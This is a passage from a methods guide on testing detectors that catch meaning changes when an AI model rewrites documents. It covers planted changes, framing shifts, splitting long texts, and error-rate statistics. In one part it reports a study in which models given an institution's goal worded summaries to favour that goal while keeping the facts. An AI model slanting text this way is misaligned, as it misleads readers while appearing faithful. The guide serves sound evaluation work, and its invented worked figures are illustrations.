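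As with the damage scale of Eigler and colleagues, a higher level does not always mean greater harm, because each level mixes important facts with less important ones. At level 1, an answer about who breaks a tie in the US Senate cites the wrong article of the constitution but still correctly names the vice president. At the same level, an answer about who wrote a song names the wrong composer. (The next sentence still attributes it to the right one, so the answer also contradicts itself.)

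### Plotting recall against severity

A plot of recall against severity shows how serious a change must be before a judge catches it. Readers first rate the severity of every planted change without knowing how any judge scored it. Three or four severity levels are probably enough, and using fewer levels puts more changes in each. In a pilot for *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which rates errors in models' answers on nine levels, human raters reliably distinguished only six. The tester then plots recall at each level with its confidence interval, using separate lines for changes of one or two words and changes to whole sentences.

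*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) contains a plot of this kind for systems that look for planted errors in scientific papers. Detection rose with severity for most types of error. The strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. These systems had no original to compare with, so a judge that has the original should do better on subtle changes.

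Each severity level also needs its own controls. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in records of AI agents working with patient data and used fixed rules to assign each error a level of potential harm. When six judges saw only an agent's final answer, they missed 11% of the errors at the highest level, but they also flagged 56% of the correct records. On a plot, 89% recall against a 56% false-alarm rate would look like some real ability to spot dangerous errors.

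All 12 errors at that level were of types that left the final answer unchanged, so a judge that saw only the answer received the same text with or without the error and could not have detected it. Judges must have flagged the correct versions of these records about as often as the faulty ones. To avoid counting such flags as detections, Ghafouri subtracts the share of correct records flagged from the share of their altered copies flagged. Over all the planted errors that left the answer unchanged, the difference was −1 percentage point when the judges saw only the answer and 80 points when they saw the full records. A tester can plot this difference beneath the recall at each severity level.

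Severity ratings should come from the readers, not from the judge. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of translation evaluation, finding an error and rating its severity are partly independent abilities. Both language models and trained experts often found major errors but rated them as minor. A detector that discards everything the judge rates as minor will therefore lose some serious changes that the judge found. A tester can measure this loss by comparing recall before and after the filter.

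### Splitting long documents

If recall falls with length, one remedy is to split a long document and have the judge compare one piece at a time. Each altered sentence then makes up a larger share of the text in each comparison. But the judge also has several chances to raise a false alarm on a faithful rewrite, as an entailment model does when it checks every sentence.

Suppose a judge catches 60% of changes in whole documents of 100 sentences and flags 3% of the controls. In pieces of ten sentences, it catches 85% of the changes and wrongly flags 1% of the pieces. If any flagged piece counts as a flag for the document, and the judge's errors are independent, the results are:

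| Method | Comparisons | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 1 | 60% | 3% |
| Separate pieces of ten sentences | 10 | 85% | 10% |
| Pieces of ten sentences, starting every five | 19 | 96% | 17% |

Recall here counts a flag only if the flagged piece contains the change. The 96% is optimistic, because a judge that misses a change in one piece will often miss it in the overlapping piece too.

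He and colleagues found a similar trade-off between recall and precision. When they asked for all types of error in one prompt and included examples, splitting the documents raised Qwen3-14B's recall from 40% to 54% but lowered its precision from 46% to 19%. Wrong reports rose from about 1.2 to about 4.3 for each correct one. When they instead asked about one type of error at a time, splitting raised average precision and lowered average recall.

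They recommend using whole documents, partly because many of their errors were contradictions between distant passages, which no single piece contains. Splitting a document is less of a problem for a detector of meaning change. If a rewrite alters a growth rate on page 2, the judge can compare it with page 2 of the original and does not need the table on page 30.

The size of the pieces matters too. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tested translation metrics on pieces of one, three, six and nine sentences, moving forward one sentence at a time and averaging the scores. The study measured how often a metric scored a translation higher than a damaged copy, where guessing would give 50%. When the damage was a missing sentence, a metric based on GPT-4o-mini succeeded about 90% of the time with single sentences, 93% with three and 75% with nine. Dahan and colleagues acknowledge that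 the decline is partly due to averaging. Taking the lowest score instead, as with entailment models, would avoid the dilution.

Single sentences were too short to show some damage, such as tenses that don't match from one sentence to the next. Dahan and colleagues therefore recommend passages of about three sentences. They worked with translations and older models, so it would be better to try several lengths than to adopt theirs.

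Their test also included a harmless edit, splitting one sentence into two. COMETKiwi, which compares a translation with its source, scored the split version lower 68% of the time when the text was one sentence long and 85% of the time when it was nine. This metric was more likely to penalise a faithful text when the text was longer, so testers need controls at every length they try.

Splitting a rewrite is harder than splitting a copy, because the assistant may have moved or merged passages. If the staff handbook's payroll condition moves from the section on travel to the section on pay, a judge working section by section may report one omission and one addition, though the meaning is the same. It helps to split at headings and, as with entailment models, to include neighbouring sentences from the original. If the judge reports an omission or addition, a second request can check whether the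 claim appears elsewhere in the other version.

A tester should measure the whole procedure, including the splitting and any second request, and count flags per document. Some controls should contain moved passages, and some planted changes should fall next to where the program splits the text.

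## Planting shifts of framing and connotation

Suppose the trial report also has a sentence about side effects: "The company said that 14 patients had fainted." An assistant rewrites it as "The company admitted that 14 patients had fainted." The event, the number and the source are the same, so a person checking claim by claim could easily pass the rewrite. But the company now seems to have had something to hide, and many readers would think worse of it.

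Language models make changes like this when they have a goal to promote. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models and variants six facts about a subject such as an insurance plan and asked for a summary. One prompt was neutral, and the other gave the model an institution's goal, such as enrolling more families. The summaries written with a goal still included about 99% of the facts, but all 12 models worded them more favourably to the goal. In one summary, an annual limit of $8,900 on a family's costs became "just $8,900". A check of the facts alone would find almost nothing wrong with such summaries.

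### Types of shift

The table gives an invented example of each type. The last column shows the result an entailment test should give under a strict reading of the words.

| Type | Before | After | What the new wording suggests | Strict entailment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting verb | "The company said that 14 patients had fainted." | "The company admitted that 14 patients had fainted." | The company had something to hide | Forward test flags |
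| Evaluative adjective | "The drug is inexpensive." | "The drug is cheap." | The drug is of poor quality | Both directions pass |
| Loaded noun | "The trial had 412 participants." | "The trial had 412 guinea pigs." | The investigators exploited people | Both directions pass |
| Hidden agent | "The company ended the trial early." | "The trial ended early." | Nobody was responsible | Reverse test flags |
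| Order and emphasis | "Fourteen patients fainted, but the drug worked." | "The drug worked, but 14 patients fainted." | The fainting matters more than the benefit | Both directions pass |
| Presupposition (something a sentence takes for granted) | "The company did not publish the data." | "The company failed to publish the data." | The company should have published them | Both pass, unless the implied duty counts as a claim |
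| Added moral comment | "Half took a placebo." | "Half took a placebo, which is shameful." | The trial was unethical | Forward test flags |

Removing a hedge or an attribution also affects how readers judge a claim, but it deletes information, so it belongs with the changes of fact.

### Why an entailment test passes them

Entailment depends only on the conditions under which a text is true. "The trial had only 412 participants" makes the trial sound small, and "The trial had fully 412 participants" makes it sound large. But both sentences are true exactly when the trial had 412 participants, so each entails the other. Even a perfect entailment model would therefore miss a change from one to the other, including when it checks entailment in both directions.

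Some shifts change a claim slightly. "Admitted" implies that the patients really fainted, while "said" leaves open that the company was wrong. The edit to "The trial ended early" removes the information about who ended it. If another sentence names the company, the reverse test should pass this change too. Differences this small may or may not change an entailment model's output.

Testers should therefore record whether each planted shift changes a claim on a strict reading, and report recall separately for the shifts that don't. Otherwise, an entailment model that catches every added moral comment but no other shifts might appear to detect framing shifts in general.

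The other detectors have trouble with these shifts. A text diff marks a change to "admitted" just as it would mark a change to "stated". A model judge may pass the change because the main claim survives, as the judges Kwon tested did when hedges were removed.

### Natural examples from Wikipedia

Wikipedia requires its editors to write from a neutral point of view, and they regularly correct sentences that break this rule. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected corrections from 2004 to 2019 that editors had justified by the rule. Their Wiki Neutrality Corpus has 181,496 pairs of sentences from before and after an edit. In 55,503 of the pairs, the editor changed or deleted a single word.

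A tester can reverse these edits, using the editor's version as the original and the earlier version as the slanted rewrite. For example, "Most of the gameplay is based on DDR" becomes "Most of the gameplay is pilfered from DDR", and a book "alleging" a conspiracy becomes one "revealing" it.

Pryzant and colleagues sorted a random sample of 500 pairs by hand. About 58% involved subjective or one-sided words, such as "pilfered". Another 25% involved words that make a claim seem more or less believable, such as "revealing". A further 12% contained assumptions about a group, such as calling a typical programmer "he". The remaining 6% were noise.

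Many of these edits also change a fact. In one pair, the editor replaced "the deepest game in the world" with "one of the deepest games in the world", which is a weaker claim. In another, the editor added that a new development's benefits were only what "its promoters hope". Testers need to check each pair claim by claim before using it as a pure framing shift. The corpus has been public since 2019, so newer models may have trained on it. The corpus is probably more useful as a source of edit types and patterns than as a test set.

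### Connotation frames

*Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) examines what verbs imply. In its example, "x violated y" casts x as the wrongdoer and y as the victim, and implies that y is valuable, that something bad happened to y, and that y is unhappy about it.

A connotation frame records these implications for one verb with nine labels, each positive, neutral or negative. Two labels cover the writer's attitude to the subject and to the object, and one covers the attitude of the subject and object to each other. The other six cover the event's effect on the subject and on the object, and the value and state of mind of each. Rashkin and colleagues collected labels for 1,000 common verbs. People in a pilot had found it hard to judge verbs without context, so the main study put each verb in five short sentences and had three people rate each sentence.

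A tester can use the labels to find verbs that describe the same action but imply different attitudes. Rashkin and colleagues list "guard" as favourable to both the subject and the object. Changing "The company kept its data to itself" to "The company guarded its data" would therefore favour the company, while "The company hoarded its data" would make it look worse. But the labels describe a verb's typical uses and may not fit a particular sentence, so people still have to rate each planted shift in context.

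### Planting both slants in the same place

A tester can make four copies of the trial rewrite that differ in only one word:

| Copy | Wording | Implied attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "The lead investigator said that the drug may also reduce the risk of stroke." | None intended |
| Neutral swap | "The lead investigator stated that ..." | None intended |
| Favourable slant | "The lead investigator noted that ..." | The writer accepts the claim |
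| Unfavourable slant | "The lead investigator claimed that ..." | The writer doubts the claim |

The neutral swap serves the same purpose as the harmless third copy used with other planted changes. It should replace as many words as the slanted versions do, with words that are about as common, because a detector might flag a synonym just for being unusual.

The opposite slant shows whether the detector notices a change of attitude or only certain kinds of words. Suppose a tester makes 200 such sets of four and gets these results:

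| Copy | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Control | 4% |
| Neutral swap | 10% |
| Favourable slant | 25% |
| Unfavourable slant | 55% |

The detector flags 25% of edits that add a favourable slant and 55% of those that add an unfavourable one. It also flags 10% of the neutral swaps, so only about 15 and 45 percentage points of these rates are due to the slant. An overall recall of 40% would not show how much better the detector is at catching unfavourable slants than favourable ones.

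Some types of shift need a different arrangement. If the control is "The company ended the trial early", one slant hides the agent ("The trial ended early") and the other stresses it ("It was the company that ended the trial early"). When the shift is in the order of two facts, the control already uses one of the two possible orders, which leaves only one to plant. The neutral swap can then reverse two details that favour nobody, such as the patients' age and blood pressure.

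The record for each shift should also name its target. "The company admitted that 14 patients had fainted" is unfavourable to the company but may be favourable to the journalists who uncovered the story.

### Rating the shifts blind

The tester knows which slant was intended, but readers may not see it. A panel should therefore rate each shift without knowing how or where the tester edited the text. Each rater sees the control and one other copy in random order, and answers two questions:

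- Do the two texts state the same facts?
- Which text is more favourable to the drug, and is the difference slight or large?

The second question gives a score from −2 to 2, with 0 for no difference. Each rater should see only one pair from each set of four, because seeing "noted" and then "claimed" would reveal what the tester was doing. The same panel also rates the neutral swaps. If 20% of raters see a favourable slant in "stated", 30% seeing one in "noted" is weak evidence that the planted shift worked.

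Pryzant and colleagues used a similar design. Crowdworkers compared sentences before and after an edit without knowing which was the original. They rated the Wikipedia editors' versions as less biased by an average of 0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the change in meaning at an average of 1.1 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different). Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 for bias but only 0.33 for meaning. People evidently agree more easily on which text is slanted than on whether a slant changes the meaning, which is a good reason to ask about them separately.

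Giannouris and colleagues separately asked annotators which of two summaries would make a reader more likely to act as the institution wanted, and which gave a better impression than the evidence justified. For the 25 pairs that had scored highest for distortion, annotators picked the summary written with a goal in 80% of answers to the first question, but in only 56% of answers to the second. A text can persuade readers without misleading them, so a tester should decide in advance which effect the detector is meant to catch.

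If a model judge rates the same pairs, it should rate each pair in both orders. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how rewriting changes the certainty of a text, did this with a five-point comparative scale and checked whether the two ratings agreed.

The panel should include the kinds of people who will read the documents. Patients may object to "guinea pigs" when doctors don't, and political news needs readers with different political views. Experience with editing matters too. In *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 neutralised biased Wikipedia sentences, and crowdworkers judged its versions more neutral than the Wikipedia editors' versions 70% of the time.

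### Disagreement as part of the label

Even careful raters disagree about connotation. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, average agreement (alpha) was only 0.25. The researchers argue that raters differed mostly about degree, because they rarely chose opposite labels. The answers on whether an event was good or bad for the object support this argument, since only about 5% of pairs of answers were opposites. About 50% of the verbs ended up with a positive label and 20% with a negative one, so pairing answers at random would have produced opposites roughly 20% of the time (2 × 0.50 × 0.20).

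On the writer's attitude to the object, about 4% were opposites. But only 5% of the verbs had a negative label here, and 37% had a positive one, so random pairing would produce roughly 3%. (Both calculations are rough because the final labels average 15 answers.) The low figure therefore doesn't show that people agreed on the direction. Planting equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable slants avoids this problem, because raters who were guessing would often contradict each other.

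Keeping all the raters' answers is better than reducing them to a majority label. An average of zero might mean that ten raters saw no difference, or that five read "cheap" as a compliment and five as an insult. A detector that flags the word is probably wrong in the first case and right in the second.

The full set of answers also allows the tester to calculate recall for different levels of agreement. Suppose ten people rate each of 100 planted shifts, and the detector gives these results:

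| Raters who saw the intended slant | Shifts | Caught | Recall on all shifts with at least this much agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 7 or 8 | 30 | 18 | 72% |
| 5 or 6 | 30 | 9 | 56% |
| 4 or fewer | 20 | 3 | 48% |

The same detector has a recall of 90% if only shifts that nearly every reader notices count, and 48% if every planted shift counts. Both figures are correct, but the first measures recall only on the most obvious shifts. Reporting the whole table lets users choose what share of readers must notice a shift for it to count. A newspaper might worry about a slant that three readers in ten would notice, while a company tidying its internal notes might not.

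Shifts that few raters noticed should not become controls, because some readers saw a slant in them. The rows are also approximate. If seven of ten raters see a slant, the share among all similar readers could plausibly be from about 40% to 90%.

### Counting changes of tone

Another way to measure framing is to classify the tone of each text and its summary, and count how often the two differ. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 21.86% of cases.

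In a test on 500 product reviews, the classifier predicted star ratings from the text and put 92% of the reviews in the correct one of the three classes. Each comparison uses two labels, so if the classifier's errors on the original and the summary were independent, it would label both correctly only 85% of the time (0.92 × 0.92). The tone would then appear to change in up to about 15% of summaries even if it never did. For three of the four models, the measured rate of tone change on reviews was between 14.5% and 16%.

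The true error is probably smaller than that, since a summary repeats much of its original and the classifier may misread both in the same way. Some reviewers' star ratings also don't match what they write. But Alessa and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on news interviews, where the tone appeared to change in 22% to 26% of summaries. Most of those changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. With GPT-3.5, for example, 8.6% of the summaries went from neutral to negative and 11.2% from negative to neutral. A classifier that labeled borderline texts inconsistently would produce the same pattern.

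Their printed example shows how hard borderline cases are to classify. A reviewer likes a tablet's apps and weight but dislikes its storage, speakers and battery, and is returning it. The classifier labelled this review neutral and a short summary of it negative, although many readers would call both negative.

To measure how much of the 21.86% is noise, a tester could run the classifier on a control set of faithful paraphrases that a panel has judged to have the same tone as the originals, and count how often the label changes. Even a perfect classifier would miss most planted shifts if it had only three labels. For example, changing "said" to "admitted" in a neutral article will usually leave the article's label neutral.

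### The paraphrase control in FRAGILE

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, did include a paraphrase control. Their test set, FRAGILE, gives a language model a choice between two options, such as which patient to treat first or which side should win a court case. They reframed each case in one of three ways and measured how often the model changed its decision after the reframing and after a plain paraphrase. The table gives the range across three small models.

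| Framing | Decisions changed by the framing | Decisions changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that appeals to particular values | 36% to 47% | 18% to 22% |
| Stress on short-term or long-term results | 23% to 38% | 16% to 23% |
| More vivid wording | 9% to 17% | 11% to 19% |

Vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did. Without this control, it would appear to have changed up to 17% of them. Wording that appealed to values had roughly twice the effect of a paraphrase, so much of its effect probably comes from the framing.

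Some of the reframed texts may also have changed the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which many readers would see as a different description of the post. Each reframing favoured the option the model had not chosen at first, so the results do not compare opposite slants on the same case.

FRAGILE measures whether framing changes a model's decisions, not whether the model can detect the framing. A model could change its decision without being able to identify the words responsible, or it could flag a slant and still make the same decision. The results therefore can't give a detector's recall, but they show why every planted slant needs a neutral swap for comparison.

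### Tests of detectors

No published test seems to plant framing shifts in rewrites and measure how many a detector catches when it compares each rewrite with its original. The closest is *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026), which used a language model to slant 60 news articles in three ways: adding evaluative words, changing the grammatical subject, and reordering the information. Each kind of slant came in three strengths, making 540 slanted articles, half favourable to their target and half unfavourable. According to the paper, all of them passed checks that the facts had stayed the same.

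Three models then read one article at a time, without the original, and reported the type and direction of any slant. Kimi K2.6 got both right for 31% of the slanted articles, but reported a slant in 75% of the unedited ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash got both right for 13% of the slanted articles and reported a slant in 17% of the unedited ones. All three were best at recognising evaluative words, and they recognised the direction more often when the slant was stronger.

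A detector with access to the original should find this task much easier, because it can see that "said" has become "admitted". The high false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret because Liu started from real news articles. Some of these may already have been slanted, so some of the flags on unedited articles may have been correct.

Ashkinaze and colleagues had obtained similar results with single sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. On average, the three models they tested labelled 63% of the biased sentences as biased, but also 47% of the neutral ones. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled too many sentences as biased, while Mistral Medium labelled too many as neutral. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

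The judge that Giannouris and colleagues used compared a source fact with the summary sentence that expressed it, and classified the wording as favouring the institution's goal, opposing it or neutral. They checked 100 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 79. They saw a slant in 58 of the 66 cases where the judge reported one, though sometimes in the other direction, and in 10 of the 34 where it reported none.

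This seems to give a recall of 58 out of 68, or 85%, but the researchers chose the sample so that each of the judge's three answers made up about a third of it. If the judge had labelled 20% of all the sentences neutral, these figures would imply a recall of about 92%, and at 60%, about 67%. Planted shifts avoid this problem because the tester knows which texts are slanted before the judge labels them. The judge was also told the goal and whether each fact helped or hurt it, which an ordinary detector of meaning change would not be.

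A tester can fill part of this gap by running a judge on the sets of four with two prompts, one asking whether the meaning has changed and the other asking which text is more favourable to a named target. If recall is much higher with the second prompt, the judge can recognise slants but doesn't treat them as changes of meaning.

### Whether any wording is neutral

One objection is that no wording is neutral, so nobody can say which version is slanted. A study of Wikipedia's article on clean coal technology, cited by Ashkinaze and colleagues, gives this some support. It found that editors produced 142 different wordings of 39 facts over three years. Even calling people in a trial "participants", which may seem neutral, suggests that they had more say than calling them "subjects" does.

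A detector of meaning change, however, only has to detect whether the rewrite is more or less favourable than the original, so it doesn't need a neutral standard. Likewise, calling a swap neutral means only that the panel saw no difference between it and the control. A rewrite can therefore shift the framing by removing a slant. If the original states that the company "admitted" something and the assistant changes this to "said", the rewrite is kinder to the company, and a detector should flag it even if an editor would welcome the change. To test for this, testers should include some slanted originals. The Wikipedia edits, used in their original direction, provide natural examples.

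Using a language model to produce the neutral versions would be risky. When Liu asked the three models to rewrite the slanted articles neutrally, they reversed only 4% to 7% of the planted edits. Even when a model had correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, it reversed only 7%.

Reporting recall separately for each slant matters because a detector that catches one more often than the other can slant an organisation's documents. Suppose an assistant produces 100 rewrites that are too favourable to a drug and 100 that are too unfavourable, and editors correct every one that the detector flags. If recall is 25% for favourable slants and 55% for unfavourable ones, 75 favourable rewrites and 45 unfavourable ones remain, so errors that were originally balanced now favour the drug.

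## Computing error rates, setting a threshold and correcting a measured rate

The tester has to turn the detector's verdicts into rates. Most of the calculations here use one invented case. A tester prepares 300 altered copies, each with one planted change, and 300 controls. The detector flags 240 of the altered copies and 15 of the controls. An organisation then runs the same detector on 1,000 real rewrites, and it flags 110. The organisation wants to know how many of the 1,000 changed the meaning.

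### What counts as a catch

The count of 240 depends on the rule for a catch. If the detector also quotes the words it objects to and gives a reason, the same run could produce three different recalls:

| A catch requires | Caught | Recall | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag on the document | 240 | 0.80 | Estimating how many real rewrites changed |
| A flag at the planted place | 231 | 0.77 | Deciding whether an editor can rely on the highlighted passages |
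| The right place and the right reason | 225 | 0.75 | Finding out which changes the detector recognises |

Scoring the place requires a rule of its own. In FLAWS, the test set of errors planted in machine-learning papers, Xi and colleagues asked five models to return up to ten excerpts that might contain the error, with the most serious first. They also limited the length of each excerpt, because otherwise a model could succeed by quoting the whole paper. A program compared each excerpt with the passages that the error affected. It counted how many words somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and computed:

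similarity = 1 − word edits ÷ words in the longer text

An excerpt counted as matching the error if their similarity was above 0.5 or if a language model judged that they matched.

In the trial rewrite, removing the hedge gives "The lead investigator said that the drug also reduces the risk of stroke", which has 13 words. If a judge quotes "the drug also reduces the risk of stroke", five words are missing, so the similarity is 1 − 5 ÷ 13, or 0.62, and the quotation counts. If it quotes only "also reduces", the similarity is 0.15, although the quotation is more precise. A judge that quotes the whole sentence for the wrong reason, such as an objection to the word "said", scores 1. Text distance can therefore reject a good answer, which is a reason to add a second method. It also doesn't measure whether the judge had the right reason.

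The combined automatic score in FLAWS agreed well with human judgment. It matched two annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where they agreed with each other on whether a model had found the error. It counted six failures as successes and missed one success, which gave a total of 68 successes instead of 63.

The number of excerpts mattered more. GPT 5 found 9% of the errors with its first excerpt, 19% with its first three and 39% with all ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 on first excerpts (6.6% versus 5.9%), but much worse when all excerpts counted (19.8% versus 35.2%). DeepSeek typically listed nine excerpts and Gemini four, and wrong excerpts did not lower the score. Testers who let a detector list several differences should set the same limit for controls, where each extra item is another chance of a false alarm.

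Whichever rule the tester chooses, they must measure recall in the same unit as the count it will correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that check customer transactions, measured recall per defect type but counted flags per conversation turn, so it treats its corrected figures as rough orders of magnitude. The organisation here counted flagged documents, so the calculations below use the per-document recall of 0.80.

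### Intervals for recall and the false-alarm rate

Another 300 planted changes would probably not give exactly 240 catches, so each rate needs a confidence interval. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* items, the Wilson interval is:

centre = (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

margin = *z* ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)

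Here *z* is 1.96. For 240 of 300, the centre is 0.796 and the margin 0.045, so recall is between 0.75 and 0.84. For 15 of 300, the false-alarm rate is between 0.03 and 0.08. The upper end of the second interval is more than twice its lower end, which matters more than the interval being narrower.

Many people use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which relies on the central limit theorem and so needs a large sample. If a detector flags none of 20 controls, this formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the tester had proved that false alarms never happen. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0 to 16%.

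Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simpler formula for tests of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests are too small for it. They simulated thousands of test sets with known true rates. With 100 items, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer items. Wilson intervals performed well at every size. A tester who measures recall by type may have only 25 or 50 items of each type, so the Wilson interval is the safer choice.

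### Items that share a document

The Wilson formula assumes that the items are independent, but they often are not, because testers plant several changes in separate copies of the same rewrite. If the rewrite is long and badly organised, the detector may miss all of them.

The size of the problem depends on how similar the results within a document are. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction, the design effect:

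design effect = 1 + (items per document − 1) × correlation within documents

If the 300 altered copies come from 100 documents and the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.6. The 300 copies then carry as much information as about 188 independent ones, and the interval for recall widens from 0.75–0.84 to 0.74–0.85. Stronger clustering would widen it further. On three benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large.

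Resampling by document avoids having to estimate the correlation. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) sets out the procedure for search queries that share documents. Applied to recall, it goes as follows:

1. Group the results by source document.
2. Draw 100 documents at random from the 100, allowing repeats. Each time a document comes up, include all its results.
3. Compute recall on this new set.
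4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalls.

Each draw should also include the documents' controls, so that it gives a false-alarm rate. In the search study, resampling single queries would have treated the sample as about three times larger than it was. The effect was milder in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared research proposals in groups that shared background literature. Resampling whole groups widened its intervals by 11% to 27% and never changed the ranking of the models.

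Resampling does not make up for having very few documents. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, ordinary resampling gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets, and so did the usual formula for grouped items. For a test with 300 planted changes, one in each of 300 documents is better than 30 in each of ten.

### Comparing two detectors

Suppose detector A catches 240 of 300 planted changes and detector B catches 252 of the same 300. If the tester treats these as two separate samples, the difference of 4 percentage points has an interval from −2.1 to 10.1, so B may be no better than A.

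But both detectors saw the same texts, and many changes were easy or hard for both:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 232 | 8 |
| A misses | 20 | 40 |

Only the 28 changes on which the detectors disagree provide evidence about which is better. The standard error of the difference is:

√((share on which they disagree − difference²) ÷ *n*) = √((28 ÷ 300 − 0.04²) ÷ 300) = 1.7 points

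This gives an interval from 0.6 to 7.4 points, so B probably catches more. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no new items. If several items share a document, the tester should resample documents and recompute the difference each time.

The tester should compare the false-alarm rates in the same way before choosing B. If B flags 24 controls (8%) and A flags 15 (5%), then in 1,000 real rewrites, 80 of which changed the meaning, B would catch about three more changes than A and raise about 28 more false alarms. That is probably a bad trade for an organisation whose editors check every flag.

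### Setting the threshold

If a detector returns a score, the usual method is to decide how many false alarms the organisation can tolerate, then choose the threshold that catches the most planted changes within that limit. The tester does this on development items. Here are invented results for 200 development controls and 200 altered copies, with scores from 0 (same meaning) to 100:

| Flag scores of at least | Controls flagged | Planted changes caught |
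|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 (12%) | 178 (89%) |
| 40 | 10 (5%) | 164 (82%) |
| 50 | 6 (3%) | 146 (73%) |

With a limit of 5%, the tester fixes the threshold at 40 and runs the detector once on the test items. That run gives the recall of 0.80 and the false-alarm rate of 0.05. The development figure of 82% should not go into the report. If the tester adjusts the threshold after seeing the test result and runs the detector again, the test items have become development items, and a fair measurement requires new ones.

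The threshold should also leave a margin below the false-alarm limit. If it flags 10 of 200 controls, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 9%. An organisation that must stay below 5% should choose a threshold that flags at most three of the 200, because the interval for three has an upper end of 4.3%. This will lower recall, but more development controls would allow a less strict threshold.

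Reusing the items that a detector was fitted on to set its threshold can also push the false-alarm rate above the limit. *SynthSentry* (2026) tested a detector that looks for machine-written text in training data. When the researchers set the threshold using the documents they had fitted the detector on, it exceeded the false-alarm limit. When they used 100 separate documents for each subject area, the false-alarm rate was close to the limit. Most of the documents came from templates, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

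### From a flagged rate to a true rate

The detector flagged 11% of the real rewrites. Some of these flags are false alarms, and the detector missed some rewrites that did change the meaning. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen for a disease with an imperfect test. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave an adjustment now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

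It follows from counting where flags come from. A changed rewrite gets a flag with a probability equal to recall, and an unchanged one with a probability equal to the false-alarm rate:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate − false-alarm rate = (recall − false-alarm rate) × true rate

And dividing gives the estimator:

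true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the 1,000 real rewrites, the corrected rate is (0.11 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.08. If none of the rewrites had changed the meaning, the detector would still have flagged 50 of them, but it flagged 110. Each changed rewrite adds 0.75 flags on average, because its chance of being flagged is 80% instead of 5%. The 60 extra flags therefore correspond to 80 changed rewrites.

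We expect that the detector caught 64 of these 80 and falsely flagged 46 of the other 920, which accounts for all 110 flags. Its precision is then 64 ÷ 110, or about 0.58.

The raw rate can be too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the bias changes direction when the true rate equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. For this detector, that is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. When the true rate is below 20%, false alarms outnumber misses and the raw rate is too high. If 40% of rewrites had changed meaning, which is above 20%, the detector would flag only 35%.

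### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The estimate of 8% depends on three measured rates. The table shows how the estimate changes when each rate moves from one end of its interval to the other while the remaining two stay the same.

| Measured rate | Interval | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.03 to 0.08 | 10% down to 4% |
| Recall | 0.75 to 0.84 | 8.6% down to 7.6% |
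| Flagged rate | 0.092 to 0.131 | 5.6% up to 10.8% |

The false-alarm rate matters so much because it applies to the 920 unchanged rewrites, while recall applies to only 80. It also affects precision, which could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.75 within the same interval.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula that combines all three sources of error. If *t* is the estimated true rate, *q* the flagged rate, *r* recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the variance of the estimate is:

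[*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ real rewrites + *t*² × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ planted changes + (1 − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ controls] ÷ (*r* − *f*)²

The square root is the standard error, here 2.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 12%. A version that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples gives almost the same answer.

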